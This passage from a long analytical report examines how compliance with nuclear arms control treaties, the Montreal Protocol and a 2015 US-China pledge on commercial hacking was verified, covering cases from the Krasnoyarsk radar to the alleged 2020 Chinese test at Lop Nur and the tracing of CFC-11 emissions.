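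In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress walk around the Krasnoyarsk radar site. They found an unfinished building without the protection against nuclear blast that a radar for directing a battle would need. In October 1989, six years after the first American complaint, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government had it torn down. Later Russian accounts suggest that planners knew from the start that the location was illegal, but chose it to save money because a legal site would have been much farther north, on permafrost.

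The United States stayed in the treaty throughout, but announced that it would sign no new agreement on long-range missiles while the radar stood. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such an agreement, so the threat probably helped. The slow admission did little military harm, because the radar never operated and would have been of limited use for missile defence.

In 1985 Reagan's administration also stretched the treaty's terms by claiming that they permitted tests of missile defences in space. The Senate had understood the treaty to forbid such tests when it approved the text. Congress refused to pay for tests that relied on the new reading.

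### The American withdrawal of 2002

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The treaty forbade the defences he wanted against small attacks from countries such as North Korea. Leaving was lawful, since either side could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Relations with Russia were unusually good at the time. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia.

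The Soviet Union had warned that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. When the United States left, Russia stayed in START and negotiated further cuts, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* recounts. But it abandoned START II, which had never taken effect.

Russia may have been too poor in 2002 to respond more forcefully to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he has said that these weapons are meant to counter American missile defences, and some of them have never come under any agreement. Soviet engineers started work on a forerunner of one of them in the 1980s, while the treaty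 was in force, so the American withdrawal can't fully explain them. Still, the episode suggests that when a country lawfully leaves a treaty, the lack of an immediate response is weak evidence that leaving did no harm.

### The INF Treaty and the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Unlike most Cold War agreements, the treaty required much that the two governments had not already planned. Many of the missiles were nearly new, and neither government would likely have scrapped its own unless the other did the same.

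Inspectors from each country watched the other burn, crush or blow up its missiles. For 13 years, until 2001, each side could also make short-notice visits to the other's missile sites, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. During that time each could also keep up to 30 people at the gates of one of the other's factories. The Americans chose the factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, because it made a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one.

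American officials say that Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, in 2008. The treaty allowed either side to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to deploy the missile at sea or on aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might look legal alone, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

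The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. At first it didn't name the missile, to protect its sources, and Russia replied that it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. When an American official named it in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 the Russian army showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a missile canister, but nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister.

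Russia also made accusations, the most serious of which concerned an American missile defence base in Romania. The base's launchers closely resembled those that fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States said the base lacked the equipment and software to launch Tomahawks, but Russian inspectors had no right to check.

In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the American military fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher similar to the one at the Romanian base, over a distance that the treaty would have banned. The test made the Russian complaint look more plausible, though it didn't prove that the base could fire Tomahawks.

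The best public evidence about the 9M729 came from its use in war. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing it at Ukraine since August, and another Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres, two and a half times the range Russia had declared. Ukraine has an interest in publicising Russian violations, but outside experts also thought photographs of the debris were consistent with a 9M729.

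American intelligence detected this breach without inspectors, as it had detected the radar. Moscow gave up the radar before finishing it, but Russia deployed the 9M729 while the two governments argued, and had several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018, according to American officials. The United States had less to bargain with than in 1989, because Russia no longer badly wanted a new treaty. Trump and his advisers were also losing interest in saving the INF Treaty, partly because it did not bind China, which had hundreds of missiles in the banned range.

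### How New START counted warheads

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, set three limits on long-range nuclear forces. The last figures that each government published under its rules were these:

| What the treaty limited | Limit | United States, March 2023 | Russia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,419 | 1,549 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 662 | 540 |
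| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

The United States had volunteered its March 2023 figures after Russia stopped sharing data, according to HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*. Russia's total was one warhead below the limit, which suggests that the treaty may have kept Russia from deploying more. The United States was 131 warheads below the limit.

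The first number in the table counts the warheads actually mounted on missiles, plus one for each bomber, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons. The Arms Control Association explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. Sixty bombers carrying 16 weapons each could deliver 960, but they added only 60 to the total. Warheads in storage did not count. The limit of 800 made breakout harder by preventing either side from keeping many empty launchers that it could quickly fill.

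Twice a year each country told the other how many warheads and launchers it had and where they were. Between these reports, it notified the other whenever a missile entered or left service or moved to another site. Each missile carried its own identifying code. Russia also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the Votkinsk factory, so that American satellites could watch for it. By early 2023 the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out more than 300 inspections.

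Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operational bases and eight at sites for weapons that were not deployed. Inspectors arriving at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried. They picked one missile, and the hosts opened it. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. This limited the trade-off between openness and security, because inspectors learned the warhead count they needed and little else.

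Ten missiles a year is a small sample of several hundred. Suppose that a country puts extra warheads on a fraction f of its missiles, and that inspectors choose at random. Then

chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year = 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰

If f is 10%, inspectors have a 65% chance of catching the country within a year and a 96% chance within three. If f is 2%, the one-year chance is only 18%. But a country that put one extra warhead on 2% of its 500 missiles would gain only ten warheads, less than 1% of the limit. Inspections were therefore likely to expose cheating on a scale that might have changed the military balance, though they could easily miss smaller violations.

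### What Washington knew without inspections

The two governments agreed to pause inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that his conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that arms control talks include France and Britain. He said Russia would still respect the three limits.

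The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own data and notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. But the U.S. State Department says that the country stayed within the treaty's limits and offered to reverse its other measures if Russia returned to compliance. The United States also continued to warn Russia before missile launches, under a separate 1988 agreement.

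The United States could probably still check the limits of 700 and 800 by satellite, according to a fact sheet by the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, but warheads inside a missile were harder to count. At the end of 2022 the American government thought Russia was probably below the limit of 1,550 warheads, but by January 2025 it was less sure. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above any limit in 2024, but thought it had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

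The same report found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections, data and meetings, but that these violations did not threaten American national security. Without inspectors, the United States could therefore rule out a large breach but not a small one. The State Department accepted that inspections would not have removed all doubt, but they would have helped to deter false declarations and given analysts a baseline to compare with satellite observations. As the last Russian declaration grew older, American estimates increasingly depended on assumptions.

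### Since the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that American and Russian representatives had discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, and that Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

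The American government has made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" on the subject, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that the two governments were holding no arms control talks and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

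Neither government has announced that it has gone above 1,550, but it has become harder to know whether either has. When the Senate approved New START, it required the State Department to report to Congress each year on Russian compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that this requirement lapsed with the treaty.

Independent estimates are too rough to replace them. Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia had about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads in March 2026, according to a Russian translation of their work, Topwar's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*. About 200 of those were at bomber bases, where the treaty counted aircraft and not weapons. The other 1,596 were on missiles, which would put Russia 46 over the limit even before counting bombers. But the researchers can't see how many warheads each missile carries. If they had overestimated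 by one warhead on every tenth missile, that excess would disappear.

The same researchers find that Russia's programme to replace its Soviet-era missiles and bombers is well behind schedule. Russia may be staying near the old limits partly because it cannot easily build more launchers. Both countries could still add warheads to the missiles they have. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate in February that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster.

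### How the agreements ended

Moscow and Washington kept most of the large, countable promises in these treaties for decades. Their disputes were usually about peripheral questions, such as a radar's purpose or what a launcher could fire. The main exception was Russia's 9M729, a missile of exactly the range that the INF Treaty banned. Even so, the violation probably involved about 100 missiles by the end of 2018, roughly a twentieth of the number the Soviet Union had destroyed under the treaty.

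The INF Treaty and New START ended as relations between the two countries collapsed. Russia's stated reasons for stopping New START inspections had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with American missiles. Poor relations don't explain the end of the ABM Treaty, which George W. Bush left when relations were good. He had a new use for the missile defenses the treaty prohibited, and Russia was too weak to punish the United States for leaving.

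Russia withdrew from New START inspections years before the treaty's limits expired. It could refuse inspectors at no expense and send a political message by doing so, whereas exceeding the limits would have cost money and invited the United States to deploy its own spare warheads. If that is typical, a country that relies only on inspections to monitor a rival could lose them when it most wants to know what the rival is doing.

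### China and the limits

China has never agreed to any limit on its long-range nuclear weapons. In March 2026 DiNanno told the Senate that China had used the years when treaties bound the United States and Russia to expand its arsenal at a historic pace, and that New START had "enabled" China's rise. In a 2024 assessment, the Pentagon projected that China would have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

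Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, replied that the United States was using supposed Russian and Chinese gains from the treaty as a pretext to modernise its own weapons, according to Kommersant's *Гатилов*. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the United States the "culprit" in the arms race and urged it to accept Putin's offer.

DiNanno is right that the treaty left China free to build, but it is much less clear that China would have built fewer missiles if the United States had been free to build more. Fear of a stronger American arsenal could just as easily have made China build faster. The United States also stayed 131 warheads below its limit while China was expanding, and it could have left the treaty on three months' notice. The treaty would have restricted the United States more if the country had decided that it needed a force large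 enough to face Russia and China together, because it had already reached the limit of 800 launchers and bombers.

China's refusal reflects how much smaller its arsenal is. The Associated Press, in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), reports that China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. A freeze at those numbers would lock in a disadvantage of about eight to one, far worse than the ratio that Japanese admirals resented in 1922. But an equal limit that the United States could accept might let China more than double its force. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because the survival of a small arsenal depends partly on an enemy not knowing exactly where it is.

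China has usually said that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. It declined to join talks in 2020. It met American officials to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but then let the dialogue lapse in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026 Shen said again that China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

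On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 American ones, and he called doing so "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat his usual demand for American and Russian cuts first. He may have been softening China's position or being polite to his guests. The joint statement set no limits or timetable, and Putin said it would not force anyone to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

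## Nuclear test bans and the 2026 accusation against China

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests, which would have made it harder for either to develop new warheads. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so both governments accepted that foreign inspectors would have to visit some of the doubtful sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and that neither came from a seismologist.

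Suppose that seismograph readings left 50 tremors on Soviet territory unexplained in a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 28% chance of reaching the site of at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven visits would also have put more foreigners in places that the Soviet government wanted to keep secret. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures as well, so a compromise of five visits might not have produced a treaty.

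The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Each country could detect banned tests from outside the country conducting them, partly because the wind carries radioactive debris abroad. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow warhead development.

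### The 1996 ban and the moratoria

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. 187 countries have signed it and 178 have ratified it, according to CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that monitors the world for tests. The treaty takes effect only when all 44 countries listed in it have ratified it, and nine have not. They include China; the United States, whose Senate voted against the treaty in 1999; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

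Until then the nuclear powers rely on moratoria, voluntary promises not to test. The United States last tested in 1992 and China, officially, in 1996. These promises have lasted much longer than an earlier moratorium, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in November 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed first, on 1 September 1961, with almost no warning. It carried out a long series of tests that it must have prepared in advance. The United States resumed two weeks later.

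The 1996 treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) says all the negotiating countries understood the term to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, but *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) says they never agreed on a definition. The United States favours a "zero-yield" standard, which allows subcritical tests. In these, scientists blow up a small amount of plutonium without starting a chain reaction, as Americans do in tunnels in Nevada. A distant seismograph can't distinguish such a test from one that slightly exceeds the limit. The legal limit is therefore far below what other countries can reliably check from outside.

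### Two small tremors

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, DiNanno told a United Nations disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tonnes of TNT. American reports had raised concerns about Lop Nur, China's test site in Xinjiang, since 2019. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 treaty.

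Yeaw, DiNanno's colleague at the State Department, gave more detail on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded a tremor of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He wouldn't say how large the explosion was, or whether the United States had evidence besides the seismic data.

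The CTBTO's account changed in emphasis. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February he said it had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes or more, and these events were far below that, so he said its data alone could not establish the cause. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but only the first sounded as if it cleared China. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change hard to explain and suspects some contact between the organisation and the American government.

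To tell an explosion from an earthquake, seismologists compare the kinds of wave in a signal. An explosion pushes outward on the rock in every direction, which makes strong compressional waves (which squeeze and stretch the ground) and weaker shear waves (which shake it from side to side). In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which usually makes strong shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found that the 2020 signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would. But an earthquake sends out its waves unevenly, so a station in one direction may record only weak shear waves. NORSAR had a weak signal from a single station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

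A single station also gives a poor estimate of where a tremor happened. At 720 kilometres, an error of ten degrees in the direction of the signal moves the estimated source by about 125 kilometres. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that both are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. These locations count somewhat against the American claim, but the error could be large enough for both events to have happened at the site.

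It's also unclear why there were two events if China set off one explosion. A small earthquake and an aftershock would produce such a pair, but an explosion followed by a rockfall might too.

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes. They accept that China could have used another part of the site, or used these tunnels without leaving signs visible to satellites. They also found no tremor at the site in several public databases, but this is weak evidence against an event so small.

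Nobody has reported radioactive gas from the alleged test. Such gas would be much stronger evidence than a tremor, but a well-sealed underground explosion might not release enough to detect.

In 1997 the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM. The earthquake had occurred under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the Russian test site. The paper adds that in 2020 China could have set off ordinary explosives or carried out a permitted subcritical test. But it also cites an American report from that year that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. This secrecy is a reason for suspicion, though China is secretive about much of its nuclear programme.

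### How a cavity muffles an explosion

DiNanno said that China had hidden its explosions by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. If a bomb explodes in a tight hole, it crushes and cracks the surrounding rock and sends a strong shock through the ground. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches the walls. The rock bends slightly and springs back, and much less of the energy travels away as seismic waves.

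The United States tried decoupling in 1966 in a salt dome in Mississippi, and the cavity made the explosion look about 70 times smaller. A 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang cites, estimated that a cavity in rock would weaken the signal by a factor of only 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because of its salt lake, but Liang says China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, so the lower factors are probably the better guide.

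NORSAR estimated that the 2020 signal matched an ordinary explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi. A muffled explosion would have been larger:

| Size without a cavity (tonnes) | In rock, signal 20 times weaker | In rock, signal 40 times weaker | In salt, signal 70 times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| 15 | 300 | 600 | 1,050 |

The same tremor could therefore have come from a small explosion, a muffled one of several hundred tonnes, or no explosion at all.

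Decoupling also makes the threshold of 500 tonnes less reassuring, because that figure assumes a test without it. If a cavity in rock weakened the signal by a factor of 20, a test of 10,000 tonnes would look like one of 500. But a larger bomb needs a larger cavity, and the builders would have to hide the digging and keep radioactive gas from leaking out. They also couldn't be sure how well the cavity would work until they used it, which the National Academy study described as a serious difficulty for a country trying to cheat.

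The detection threshold can be lower in places that seismologists know well. Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, wrote in 2020 that comparison with records of earlier tests might reveal new explosions at the same site as small as a few tonnes. Even then, investigators might not have enough data to tell what caused a faint signal.

### What inspectors could have found

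If the 1996 treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. Floyd has used the case to argue for bringing the treaty into force. But an inspection might not have settled the question, because the treaty limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across. The two estimated locations were more than 50 kilometres apart, and the test site was farther away still, so the inspectors might have searched the wrong area. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would also have had to approve the inspection.

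Inspectors would have needed to arrive quickly, because the most useful radioactive gases decay within weeks or months. The United States made its accusation more than five and a half years after the event. Inspectors visiting Lop Nur today might find a suspicious cavity, but they probably couldn't date a very small explosion to 22 June 2020.

### How each side uses the doubt

Weak evidence leaves people close to where they started. As an invented example, if a single station would record a pattern like NORSAR's from 80% of small explosions and 20% of small earthquakes, the pattern would multiply the odds of an explosion by four. Someone who had put the chance of a test at 10% should then raise it to 31%, and someone who had put it at 50% should raise it to 80%. They would still disagree, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same recording.

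There are some reasons to start with a fairly high probability that China conducted a test. It has carried out only 45 nuclear tests by most counts, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so its scientists have more to learn from each new one. China may also want smaller warheads for a regional war. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that he takes the accusation seriously. The accusation fits years of construction at Lop Nur, including at least one new tunnel, and may draw on secret intelligence. But China might have dug tunnels for permitted experiments, or to be ready if the United States tested first. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that China might have intended a safety experiment with no nuclear yield and set off a small chain reaction by accident.

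The American government has used the accusation to justify preparing to test. Trump said on 30 October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before accusing China. Since nobody agrees on what China has done, an equal basis might mean an experiment too small for other countries to identify, or a full-scale explosion. Russia's defence minister, Andrey Belousov, responded to Trump's announcement by proposing that his country prepare to test as well.

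China's foreign ministry calls the American accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for resuming tests. The United States had conducted no known nuclear test by early October 2026, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. This is some evidence that the accusation was not a pretext. Rodgers and Bermudez also argue that the United States would lose by resuming full-scale tests, because it already has the best data and its rivals would learn more from their own tests.

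The doubt also protects China, which can deny the test without much fear that anyone will prove otherwise. China has urged the United States to renew its commitment to the moratorium, but it has not ratified the 1996 treaty, a step that would strengthen its own commitment.

### What counts as adequate verification

Officials argued about whether cavities could hide nuclear tests long before 2020. Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject a treaty. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to hide a test and how damaging it would be to get caught. Scientists could narrow the disagreement by measuring what instruments detect, but governments still had to decide how much risk to accept.

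Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, said in the 1980s that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The ban on testing is easier to defend on that standard than on one that requires detecting every violation, which it would fail. The National Academy study found that secret tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, and that tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes could help to improve some designs. Such tests would be useful to China, but a few of them would not make up for its much smaller arsenal.

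Rodgers and Bermudez suggest another option if the American government is determined to test. The powers could allow very small tests, perhaps below 500 tonnes, and monitor them openly. This would move the legal limit closer to what instruments can measure. But it would give up the principle that nobody tests, and a country could still use a cavity to make a larger explosion look like a permitted one.

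Daley expects the same dispute over any limit on AI training, where governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect. He warns that opponents of a limit can present every imaginable way around it as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

### Sensors and site visits

Better access to test sites has helped to settle a dispute of this kind before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT, and Reagan's administration later said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. The dispute arose partly because the rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the main Soviet site, so judging Soviet tests by Nevada's standards would overestimate their size. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded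 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. That year each country also let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion.

American officials now want something similar from China. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Kommersant's *WSJ*, the two governments held secret talks in 2026 on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed China to respond to the accusation and proposed radiation sensors, seismic instruments and advance notice of missile launches.

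China first raised the idea of mutual visits to nuclear facilities, according to a source cited by Scripps News. The two sides discussed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, and the United States was open to discussing test sites too. Some former American officials suspected that China had made the offer to improve the atmosphere before a summit. Even if so, the offer would carry risks for China if the United States accepted it. Sensors at Lop Nur could expose a future test, but they might also reveal the timing and size of permitted experiments.

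The United States is also trying to lower the detection limit on its own. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The explosion had a yield of 16 tons and was the second in a series that imitates the alleged Chinese test. Such experiments can show how newer instruments record a muffled explosion. They might also help analysts interpret the recordings from 2020, although they can't add data to them.

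American officials were preparing a proposal for verifying that nobody conducts small nuclear tests, and they hoped to share it with the other four permanent members of the Security Council by the end of 2026. The three-way statement from Shenzhen on 19 November contained no verification steps, according to the Arms Control Association. By the end of November, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced an agreement on sensors or site visits.

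## Two Chinese promises outside arms control: ozone-destroying gases and commercial hacking

Using only air samples from remote places, scientists found evidence in 2018 that someone was breaking the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that obliges its members to phase out gases that destroy the ozone layer. Within a year they had traced much of the pollution to eastern China. The gas was CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam. It breaks down in the stratosphere and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Members had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Each country reports its own production to a United Nations secretariat, and by that year the reported total was close to zero.

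### An unexpected rise

Old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, so some would keep reaching the air after the ban, but less each year. Scientists can estimate how much from a simple balance:

amount released in a year = amount destroyed in a year − fall in the total in the air

To use round numbers, suppose the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of the gas and sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, then 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air that year.

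Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%.

This method can mislead because CFC-11 breaks down only high in the atmosphere, and a change in the winds that carry it there could slow its decline without any new emissions. Montzka and his colleagues simulated such changes and found that they might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions. Two other observations pointed to a new source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by half, as it would if factories in the north were releasing more. And at the Mauna Loa Observatory in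 Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall in step with industrial gases that autumn winds bring from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

The extra gas probably didn't come from old foam. The rate of leakage would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used the most CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

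### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Monitoring stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan recorded brief spikes of CFC-11 when wind brought polluted air from nearby industrial regions, and the spikes had grown since 2013. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined these readings with weather records to work out where the polluted air had been. Most of the new emissions came from in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China* reports that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. It adds that the scientists could not have traced the emissions if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometres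 further west or south.

Air samples can't identify a factory or its customers. Investigators on the ground did part of that work in 2018, when they found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. One possible motive is that the supply of first-generation substitutes became restricted in 2013 and some foam makers did not want to switch to the next generation.

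The Chinese government promised to crack down on illegal production. By 2019 it had already found and closed some illegal plants over several years, according to The Conversation (2019). In 2020 a court in Zhejiang fined a foam company for using CFC-11 and jailed its head. Emissions had fallen sharply by then, as NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) shows (NOAA is the American government's atmospheric research agency):

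| Emissions of CFC-11 (thousands of tonnes a year) | 2008–2012 | 2014–2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 7.2 ± 1.5 | 15 ± 4 | 5 ± 1 |
| World | 56 ± 10 | 70 ± 10 | 52 ± 10 |

Eastern China's emissions were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. This drop accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global fall.

The scientists' exposure of the breach probably deserves much of the credit for ending it, but CFC-11 production seems to have started falling before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Factories that make CFC-11 also tend to release carbon tetrachloride, the raw material, and CFC-12, a by-product. Readings of those two gases suggest that production in eastern China was declining during 2017 and 2018. In 2017 Beijing's campaign against air pollution closed many small factories in the same region, and some makers of CFC-11 may have shut down for that reason.

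### Who broke the Montreal Protocol

Private firms probably made and used the gas without orders from Beijing. CFC-11 had no military value, and the money foam makers saved was trivial to the Chinese government. The government had also agreed in 1999 to close China's CFC plants in return for $150 million from a fund financed by richer countries.

Some officials may still have known. NOAA estimates that by 2019 foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013. Adding several years of extra emissions implies illegal output of around 100,000 tonnes. Factories can't easily make and sell that much of a banned chemical unless some local officials are bribed, inattentive or reluctant to close an employer. Nobody has shown publicly which of these it was, or how high in the government anyone knew about it.

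Scientists have not identified the regions behind the rest of the global rise, because few stations monitor India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Emissions in 2019 might still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes higher than they would have been without the illegal production. Part of that excess would be gas leaking from the new foam, which will keep leaking for decades even if no one makes more of the gas. The damage to the ozone layer will probably be small if the reductions last.

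### The threat of sanctions in 2015

Xi Jinping made the second promise in person. For years American companies had accused Chinese hackers of stealing designs, formulas and business plans. The American government accepted that governments hack each other for military and political secrets, and did so itself, but it objected to a government stealing from foreign companies to help its own companies.

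In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, publicly blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of such theft. China denied it. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents about American hacking, which made it awkward for President Barack Obama to press the complaint.

In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers, the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with hacking for commercial gain. China was not going to hand them over, but the charges showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of foreign hackers and of companies that benefited from their thefts. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that he was preparing to use it against Chinese companies, just before Xi's state visit. On 16 September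 Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By then Xi had sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate.

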